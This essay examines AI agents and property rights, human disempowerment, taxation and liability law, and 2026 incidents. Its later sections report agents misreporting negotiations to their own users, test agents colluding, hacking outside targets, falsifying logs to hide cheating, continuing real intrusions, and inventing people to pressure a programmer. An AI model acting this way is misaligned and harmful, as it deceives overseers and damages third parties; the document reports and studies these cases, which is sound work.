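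Today's agents have simpler problems with loyalty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) observes that developers have built them to help whoever they are talking to, which is a problem when they are talking to the other side. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget while negotiating a rental and changed its financial advice in response to made-up endorsements.

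Keeping the user involved helps, but it also gives the agent someone else to mislead. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) compared negotiations with and without a user, played by another AI, whom the agent could consult. Agents with a user got 13.7% more on average. But in 14.3% of the games with a user, agents misreported the state of the negotiation to their own user, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. One agent said it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although there was no time limit.

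This misconduct was unrelated to how good the final deal was, so a client who judged her agent by its results wouldn't have detected it. Project Deal suggests that she might misjudge the results too. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) therefore argues that developers should test directly whether agents carry out their duties to the people they represent. Pan and colleagues found the misconduct by having a more capable AI read the transcripts. A client could do the same, but she would then have to trust that AI.

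She could hire several advisers and reward any that exposed another's dishonesty. They don't have to like her for this to work, but they must be unable to collude. Copies of one model, which Yudkowsky and Soares would count as a single AI, might share the same aims and gain nothing by betraying one another.

She could also limit how much of her property any one adviser controls. This is closer to the flat ban in the case of the market lease than to judging the quality of advice. If each of the thousand clients let the adviser handle only a tenth of her property, robbing them all would bring it 10,000 but lose it 19,000 in fees, so a selfish adviser would stay honest as long as clients would notice the theft. Each client would need nine other advisers for the rest of her property, and the limit would protect her only if those nine weren't working with the first.

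## Keeping title while losing wealth share and political power

An owner with honest advisers might never sign a bad contract and still end up with little influence over the world she lives in. Suppose machines gradually take over paid work, so that people live on what they own, while wealth held by AIs grows faster than theirs. Governments then raise most of their revenue from AI businesses and use machines as police and soldiers, so they lose less by neglecting their citizens. The laws that protect human property could stay in force throughout, but the people who depend on those laws would have less and less power to defend them. This could happen without anyone planning it, and it could stop at several points.

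### When work stops paying

Machines that are better than people at everything don't necessarily put people out of work. If machines are scarce, their owners do best to use them where they are worth most and hire people for other jobs. People then have what economists call a comparative advantage in those other jobs. When a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Goldstein and Salib, who wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, answered that much would depend on whether humans keep at least a comparative advantage in producing some goods.

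However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, employers won't pay her much more than ten cents, even if she needs ten dollars to eat. People could still earn a living if machines stayed scarce or expensive, or if customers insisted on human nurses and musicians. But high wages during the transition wouldn't prove that people could earn a living after it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) includes a simplified projection in which wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete.

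In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would remove a limit on inequality. Thomas Piketty had claimed that wealth tends to concentrate over generations unless redistribution, war or spendthrift heirs break it up. They think he was wrong about the past, because tools need workers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20–40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%.

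The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital owners would receive 100% of income only under extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every job, or capital must outgrow wages forever. For capital to keep growing, each new machine has to earn enough to cover its loss of value and still reward savers for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, the next machine must always earn 33% a year, however many there already are. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with owners receiving 70% or 80% of income. People would then still earn taxable wages and could still strike, so they would keep some of their political influence.

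### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%. Human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%. In the table, total wealth starts at 100.

| Years | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 117 | 91% |
| 100 | 13,019 | 13,781 | 49% |
| 150 | 149,290 | 1,617,718 | 8% |
| 200 | about 1.7 million | about 190 million | 0.9% |

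This would happen even if the AIs weren't better investors. If everyone earned 10% a year and humans spent half of their earnings, the result would be the same. The timing depends heavily on the growth rates. In the table, AIs overtake humans after 99 years, but they would take about 240 years if their wealth grew at 7%. If automation were so productive that human wealth grew by 50% a year and AI wealth by 100%, they would take only 16 years.

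Human wealth is also more than 130 times as large after a century. People would be far better off in goods that machines can make in any quantity, and for those goods it would matter little to them that AIs owned even more. In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily take a thousand times what he has now, and freedom from ageing, even if other people owned galaxies.

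A falling share of wealth matters for buying things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, it rises 268-fold in the first century. Human wealth rises only 131-fold, so humans can afford about half as much land as at the start. After 200 years they can afford less than a hundredth as much. People who already own their homes don't have to buy that land, but they still need food and energy, which take land to produce.

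This problem may be a long way off. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income, and note that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect the resource share to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried. They think that even in an economy booming by the usual measures, AI businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop supplying some necessities because people could no longer pay enough for them.

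Humans could also keep most of their share by putting a tenth of their wealth into the investments that grow at 10% and never spending any of it. They would then own about 91% of all wealth after a century instead of 49%.

But many people have little to invest or can't buy into the fastest-growing businesses. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies, which are mostly closed to small investors, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Of the public shares held by American households, the richest 1% own 54% and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. So humans as a group could remain rich while most individuals owned very little.

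### Whether the titles would still count

Trammell and Patel focus mainly on inequality between people. Without a steep, worldwide tax on capital, they expect almost everything to end up with the people who were richest when automation arrived, or their heirs, and especially with those who save the most. This conclusion holds only if property claims survive the transition and humans continue to own the machines.

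Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from these assumptions but thinks the assumptions are absurd. If AIs can own capital, he expects them to earn the best returns and end up with nearly all of it, even if they respect every human title. He also collects objections from other writers. Yudkowsky compares relying on human property law in a world of superintelligent AIs to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine that AI with such fantastic abilities would still be subject to human control and the property laws of 2025. Even in a peaceful world of abundance, he expects people's ideas about property to change considerably.

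Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, mocks faith in AI stocks as the comforting belief people turn to when they stop believing their labour will always be valuable. Mowshowitz takes from him the argument that humans' shares of capital and of the capacity for violence both fall towards zero, and that humans then lose control of the state as well.

Yudkowsky objects that AIs would ignore human law. Thompson's and Kulveit's worries apply even if AIs obey the law, because whoever controls the state can change it.

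Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, complains that economists who write about very advanced AI change the numbers in their models but assume that the structure of society stays much the same. The wealth table has this weakness too, since it assumes that owners and titles stay recognisable for two centuries.

A commenter in the discussion of *On owning galaxies* argues for continuity, suggesting that AIs might follow their makers' written instructions, including an instruction to obey national law, as a good remote worker would. The rich and powerful people overseeing the transition would have reason to preserve the existing order, and nobody would have much time to replace it. Another commenter replies that new elites have often used technological upheavals to overthrow old ones. Both could be right if property survives the transition because everyone is too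 busy to change it, then loses its protection decades later.

People could also lose their titles without becoming poor. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the possibility that benevolent superintelligences would themselves level out human inequalities. But the essay isn't optimistic about this, because AI companies would have to tell their systems to use their own moral judgement.

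### States that don't need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. Consumer spending is about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families may not last.

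Suppose a government spends 10 on a child's education and later collects an extra 15 in tax on her earnings. It gains 5 even if it cares nothing for her. If machines do the work instead, the extra tax might be only 1, so the government would lose 9 and need some other reason to educate her. Competition could make such spending harder to afford, since a country that spends heavily on its people may fall behind one that spends the money on AI.

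*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares governments that no longer need their citizens' work to rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxing that work. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource revenue per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and in each country the same autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Governments that don't need their citizens' work can therefore differ greatly in how they treat them.

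The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that autocrats share resource wealth when they face credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine, who cite this research, doubt that such threats would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They have more hope for institutions that are already strong before the money arrives. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. But only about 30% of Norway's government revenue comes from oil, and the state still needs Norwegians to do its work. Norway shows that good institutions can manage a windfall, but it would be harder for them to survive if the state no longer needed the public.

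Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the need for human labour. In their view, people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can destroy things, and new technology could spread destructive power widely. They suggest that societies could also find deliberate ways to keep power spread out once work no longer does so, just as some people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit.

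However, a government with advanced AI could also prevent sabotage and protest more easily. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. A population that relied mainly on threatening to use a biological weapon would also endanger itself, and even a friendly government would have good reason to disarm it.

Redistribution would solve one problem but worsen another. If people live on government payments, the government gains economic leverage over them while losing its economic dependence on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that responsibility for protecting human interests would shift from the economy to the state, which faces its own pressure to neglect them. Meanwhile, AI businesses could use their growing wealth to influence legislation and public opinion.

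It is uncertain whether people will lose their wealth share and political power while keeping title to their property. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but very bad. He thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like Kulveit's assume AI progress continues uninterrupted as people lose power. Politics could interrupt it, because people who lose their jobs will still have votes for some time and may use them to slow AI down. They may also vote to claim a share of what AI earns. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output separately from those of labour and capital, which might warn voters while they can still act.

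### How the same tax can ruin people or support them

Taxation is a good test of whether legal title protects anyone, because a government can tax away most of a property's value while the owner keeps the title.

Suppose a family has an income of 50 a year and owns the land under its house. The land's rental value is 10 a year, and the government taxes it at 60% of that, so the family pays 6. Then AI companies start looking for data centre sites, and the rental value rises to 100. At the same rate, the tax is now 60, which is more than the family's whole income, so the family has to sell.

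A buyer would keep 40 a year after tax, so one who wants a 5% return would pay 800 for the land. If the family invests the 800 at 5%, its income rises from 50 to 90. But renting similar land now costs 100, so the family can't afford to live anywhere like its old home. At a tax rate of 100%, it would have had to give up the land for nothing.

The tax applies to everyone and doesn't mention humans. AI companies pay it too, out of what their land earns, so it would probably alarm them much less than an open seizure of human property. The East India Company's tax on the landlords of Bengal worked in much the same way.

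If the government instead shared the revenue equally among human households, a family with an average plot would pay 60 and get 60 back. If AI companies owned most of the valuable land, the family would get back more than it paid. Taxing land is also efficient, because owners can't respond by making less of it or moving it abroad. The danger depends on who sets the rate and who receives the money. A government that answered to humans could use the tax to support them, but an AI-dominated government could use it to force them off their land lawfully.

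The same is true of a tax on capital. In the wealth table, a 1% tax on AI wealth after 100 years would raise 138 in one year, more than everything humans owned at the start. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort, if people could still enforce it. A constitution that banned all such taxes would protect the family's land, but it would also stop people from taxing the AIs.

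Trammell and Patel think a democracy would find it easier to redistribute wealth after full automation, because it would no longer need to reward hard work and because people tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They suggest that governments could perhaps tax inherited capital heavily without making other personal rights less secure. But AIs that did all the work could apply the same reasoning to humans who lived on inherited shares.

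A tax on consumption might miss the AIs entirely. Trammell and Patel note that, in a simple model, a flat consumption tax doesn't discourage saving if the revenue is paid back equally to everyone. Mowshowitz objects that AIs don't consume in the ordinary sense. An AI that reinvested everything would pay nothing, so the tax would mostly move money from some humans to others.

Capital can also move to a country with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who makes all new investments in the one with the lower tax. At a return of 5%, it takes her about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other country. At 100%, it takes a year at most. Governments can currently pressure small tax havens, but a country that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a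 capital tax would need worldwide cooperation, but admit that automation could make cooperation harder.

Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers, because savers who can't move their money abroad can still spend it instead of investing it. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of what they earn, they will fund only machines that return at least 10%. So they fund fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less.

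This objection is serious while people still live on wages. Once wages have disappeared, a tax can't reduce them, although slower growth would still leave less to share. Albrecht also assumes that savers are people who would rather spend than wait for a poor return. An AI with nothing it wanted to buy might keep investing at a much lower return, and a tax on its wealth would then do less damage.

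### Income or control of capital

Proposals for sharing the gains differ in whether they give people money or some control over the machines that generate it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main proposals for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to include robots that can do physical work. They leave aside how governments would raise the money. The last column of the table lists what each proposal would need to keep working.

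| Proposal | What citizens receive | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | The state can still tax AI businesses and chooses to keep paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from assets the state owns | Companies respect the state's rights as a shareholder, and the state answers to its citizens |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Courts enforce shareholders' rights, and people keep their shares |
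| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and devices that can shut down or destroy the equipment they own | Owners can use the switches before anyone disables them |

Another proposal, universal basic services, would provide necessities such as food and housing directly. Like a basic income, it depends on the state continuing to provide it.

Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to worry, as many people do, that a state would have little reason to keep paying a basic income to people it no longer needed. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Rich people pay for this partly because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats. A society could sustain this arrangement indefinitely, as in Vanderschraaf's game. But the elderly may be a special case, because they can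 vote and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old too.

Owning shares gives people somewhat more security. A company that moves abroad may escape a country's taxes, but it still owes dividends to its shareholders, and people who own shares directly don't depend on the government to pass the money on. However, a court has to make the company pay, and a future legislature could tax the dividends or cancel the shares. People might also sell their shares too cheaply, or spend the money and leave their children with nothing, so some versions of the plan would restrict sales.

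Trammell and Ho give several reasons why it might not be enough for governments to pay people cash and let them buy shares if they want them. People might save too little because they are used to being able to work. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, so a person who sold her shares would weaken her neighbours' position as well as her own. A large public fund might get better returns than millions of small investors, though it would put the state back in charge of the capital.

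Kill switches are the only option in the table that doesn't rely on a court or a government to act for the owner. Trammell and Ho include them mainly to show how far control could go, and acknowledge that putting destruction devices on critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if implemented badly. The switches would give people back something like the power to strike, but as with a strike, they would need to act together. A person who shut down one robot out of a billion would lose her own dividend and hardly affect anyone else. A stronger party that expected millions of people to act at once would have strong reason to buy the switches, disable them or build new machines without them.

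## How law reaches artificial agents, and how they have behaved

If a company that owns robots refuses to pay its shareholders, a court can fine the company or jail its managers, but it has no comparable way to compel the software that runs the robots.

Suppose a person can steal $100 and has an even chance of getting caught. A fine of more than $200 makes the theft unprofitable on average. The same fine does not deter an AI agent that owns nothing. Prison keeps a thief away from other people's property because he has only one body, but if a court orders one copy of a program deleted, other copies can carry on with the same plan.

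The agent may not fear deletion either. If its operator will switch it off when its task ends, it has hardly any future to lose. An agent that cares more about some goal than about itself may think far ahead, but its own deletion matters little to it if other copies will go on pursuing the goal.

The law can also make developers and users pay for the damage an agent causes, require developers to build obedience into the agent, or let the agent own something that a court can take away.

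### Making developers and users pay

Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, and manufacturers for harm their defective products cause. Similar rules for AI agents would give developers a reason to prevent damage even if penalties did not deter the agents.

Several people or companies may have contributed to the same accident. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five kinds of human choice. These concern the system's goal, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. Under his proposal, a developer would be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it couldn't predict the particular output, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether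 the machine was a person.

The White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but experts doubt that existing American law covers agents that go rogue, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The main federal hacking statute, for example, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. An engineer who starts a test may not intend that, and a prosecutor can't charge the agent.

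Two bills from October 2026 would fill part of the gap. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack something, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

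Contracts are shifting the cost of AI agents' mistakes onto customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that one major provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can't stop someone outside the contract from suing the provider, but it can leave the customer with losses that only the provider could have prevented. Some American banks also blame customers who let an agent into their accounts. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* describes a Senate hearing at which a nominee for a senior Treasury post wouldn't say who should pay if a rogue agent moved a customer's money.

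Even a clear rule fails if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The average harm is $5 billion a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $1 billion a year is worth having. But the developer can pay at most the $10 billion it has, so its average bill is only $100 million a year, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

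Compulsory insurance would help with smaller sums. An insurer that had to pay for all the damage would charge accordingly and insist on the safeguard, but few insurers, if any, could pay $500 billion. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If the developer has about one such accident a year, an extra $5 billion for each would match the average harm. The developer would then pay for the safeguard if it also prevented the small accidents.

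Liability also requires a defendant whom victims can identify and sue. There may be none if someone runs a freely downloadable model under a false name, or if an agent keeps working on rented computers after the company that launched it has closed. Courts could make the original developer pay for any harm that anyone causes with its model, but this would discourage developers from releasing models that strangers can modify. It also wouldn't help victims if the developer no longer existed.

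### Building obedience into the agent

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and that developers should design agents to carry them out. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The proposal focuses on high-stakes settings such as government, and on fundamental rules such as the core of constitutional and criminal law.

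The agent would have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Even though nobody can punish the agent, these duties would give developers a standard to train for. They would also help courts hold companies responsible, because an employer usually has to pay for an employee's act only if the act was wrongful, and software currently can't commit a legal wrong.

To build a law-following agent, a developer would have to decide which laws it should follow, train it to notice when an action would break one, and test whether it still refused when its user insisted. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want this kind of verification before any agent receives government power. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, and a government that replaced them with AI agents would escape that check unless the agents could refuse too.

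Hanson expected agents to keep the law because each had something to gain from it, whereas a law-following agent would do so because its developer had trained it to value obeying the law. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, describes an agent that obeys the law whether or not its user wants it to. Even people who had no way to punish such an agent could be safe around it, but only if the training worked.

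In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal argument for law-following AI but doubts that training can make agents keep obeying the law, since they might obey only while they expect someone to check.

Vague laws are another difficulty. Drivers must take "reasonable care", for instance, and lawyers can disagree about what that meant on a particular icy road. Current AI systems can read such rules and predict how a court would apply them, so developers no longer need to translate each law into computer code. However, the predictions are least reliable in new kinds of cases. An agent far better at legal argument than its overseers could also find a respectable defence for almost anything it wanted to do. Developers could tell it to stop and ask when in doubt, but this would depend on the agent judging its own uncertainty honestly.

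A law can also be clear and unjust. An agent that carried out California's act of 1850 would have helped force Native people to work. In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe responds to a related worry by saying that he has a defined set of rules in mind and doesn't think AI should follow every law. A commenter replies that a well-designed AI would follow the obviously good laws anyway, so the useful set of rules may be very small.

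That objection assumes that developers can give an AI good values and that outsiders can tell whether they have. If the law is published, outsiders can at least compare the agent's conduct with it. But whoever writes the law can also use it to direct the agent. Law-following machines would protect a family from burglars and soldiers, but they might also help collect the tax that forced the family to sell its land.

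### Giving the agent something to lose

If an agent owned 300 and cared about keeping it, a fine of more than 200 would deter it from stealing 100, just as it would deter a person. Victims would also have someone to sue when they couldn't find an owner. Assadi argues for letting AIs own property so that they have a stake in the rules, and Goldstein and Salib argue for letting them make contracts as a basis for trade. Both proposals would give agents assets that a court could seize.

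The fine works only if the agent can't put its money out of reach. An agent with many copies could keep the 300 in the name of one copy and steal with another. To prevent this, the law would have to treat the copies as a single debtor, and the court would have to know which ones belonged together. A fine also can't take more than the agent owns. With an even chance of getting caught, an agent that owns 300 would lose 150 on average, which is too little to deter a theft of 10,000. The threat of losing its own assets therefore deters an agent least when it is strong enough to take almost everything.

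A more immediate objection is that owners could use the agent to avoid liability. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into an AI-run company, which then causes $50 million of damage. If only the company is liable, the investor loses $1 million and the victims bear the other $49 million.

Delaware is considering a draft law that would let AI agents run companies in any lawful business except banking, at first in a 30-month trial, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. These companies could sue and be sued. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the governor that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thought the most likely result was "an overly generous liability shield".

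Investors in ordinary companies have limited liability too, but those companies have human directors who can lose their money or their freedom. Requiring AI-run companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance would protect their victims up to that amount.

Other states, by contrast, have denied legal personhood to AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill of 2025 would also stop AI from owning property. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, proposed a law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. Federal courts have also refused to treat a machine as the author of a copyrighted work.

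These laws determine what an agent can legally own. Software can still hold the only password to a cryptocurrency account, which gives it what economists would call an economic property right without a legal one. A court would have trouble taking that money as a fine. A Delaware company of the proposed kind would own the property, and the AI would decide what to do with it.

### What agents did in 2026

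In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, and their instructions allowed them to attack each practice target only through one specified weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most seem to have wanted information about the program that scored the test, so that they could cheat it.

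The test conditions encouraged cheating. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by its public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. Of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Restraint was rare, though the version of the report that Redwood Research published describes one agent that refused to take part and another that held back from damaging Hugging Face's machines. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators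 found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Yet the agents were developing rules among themselves. They could declare a hold on shared equipment, veto one another's plans and treat a file as belonging to a particular agent. When one such file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated to replace it. The teammate announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, then replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it. California's miners, too, respected one another's claims while driving other people off.

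The agents' rules were unreliable. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. But the rules could also protect an outsider, as when one agent asked permission to email a researcher from a hacked account and another vetoed this as manipulation.

This episode is evidence that artificial agents can keep some order among themselves while ignoring other people's property. But nearly all the agents involved were copies of one model with the same kind of goal, so it is much weaker evidence about how AIs with different aims would treat each other. The investigators relied on other AI agents to read most of the material, and warned that those agents sometimes made mistakes.

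The records also bear on deterrence. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs or make them fail, because the results would help the others. One decided that the sacrifice was rational because its chances were already close to zero. Another was reluctant to give up its remaining time and went ahead only after a teammate pressed it to keep its promise.

They did fear one penalty, because they believed that the scoring program would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% managed to do so in small tests. OpenAI hadn't included the check they feared. In this case, the threat of punishment led agents to work on concealing their cheating but didn't stop it.

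OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment. The usual filters were off in these tests too.

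In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. In another, the newer Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful program would be wrong on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published the program, and fifteen real systems ran it. In the sixth, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after breaking in. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but acknowledges that three incidents can't establish a trend.

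The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

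In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. The programmer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had switched off the developers' filters, and had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules.

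The share of runs or agents that stayed within bounds was over 99.99% in Anthropic's review, 92% at AISI and under 10% among the agents on OpenAI's message board. These figures are not directly comparable, because most of Anthropic's runs may never have come near a real company's systems, whereas the agents on the board could all see others planning an attack. The model stopped by itself in only one of the six Anthropic runs that broke into a real system. The high overall rates are therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it has both an opportunity and a reason to break the rules.

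In all three sets of tests, the agents ran without safeguards and were asked to hack something, so the results probably overstate the danger from the same models in ordinary use. The results are more relevant to agents that someone deliberately runs without safeguards.

### How companies and governments responded

No court can try the agents, so the responses concerned the organisations that ran them. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, also records a temporary halt in training. OpenAI deactivated the research model and cut off its researchers' access to it. AISI ended its runs within about an hour of the alarm and is adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

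The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that in October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each about incidents in which their agents had entered corporate and government systems.

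The FTC is investigating whether the companies took reasonable precautions and whether they misled people about safety. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that developers should be liable if the agents they instruct in a security test go on to hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

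The incidents continued during the investigation. In October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. Dickinson Wright's list of earlier targets includes an Australian government website with health information. Governments outside the United States have less power over these companies, because most of the companies' staff and assets are outside their jurisdiction.

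Congress has several competing proposals for preventing harm. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft from Anthropic that would make the largest developers test their models, submit to outside evaluation and report serious incidents. The government could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Such an order avoids the judgment-proof problem because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards, but it works only if the developer can stop the model.

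So far, companies have been able to switch their agents off once they knew what the agents were doing, but finding out took longer. Anthropic didn't discover its earliest incident, from April, until late July, and the two victims it had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything themselves.

Heavier liability would give companies a stronger reason to watch their agents closely. If a company couldn't control an agent no matter how much it spent, a large enough penalty could still deter it from running the agent. But if the agent were already running on computers that the company couldn't reach, a fine would punish the company without changing what the agent did next.
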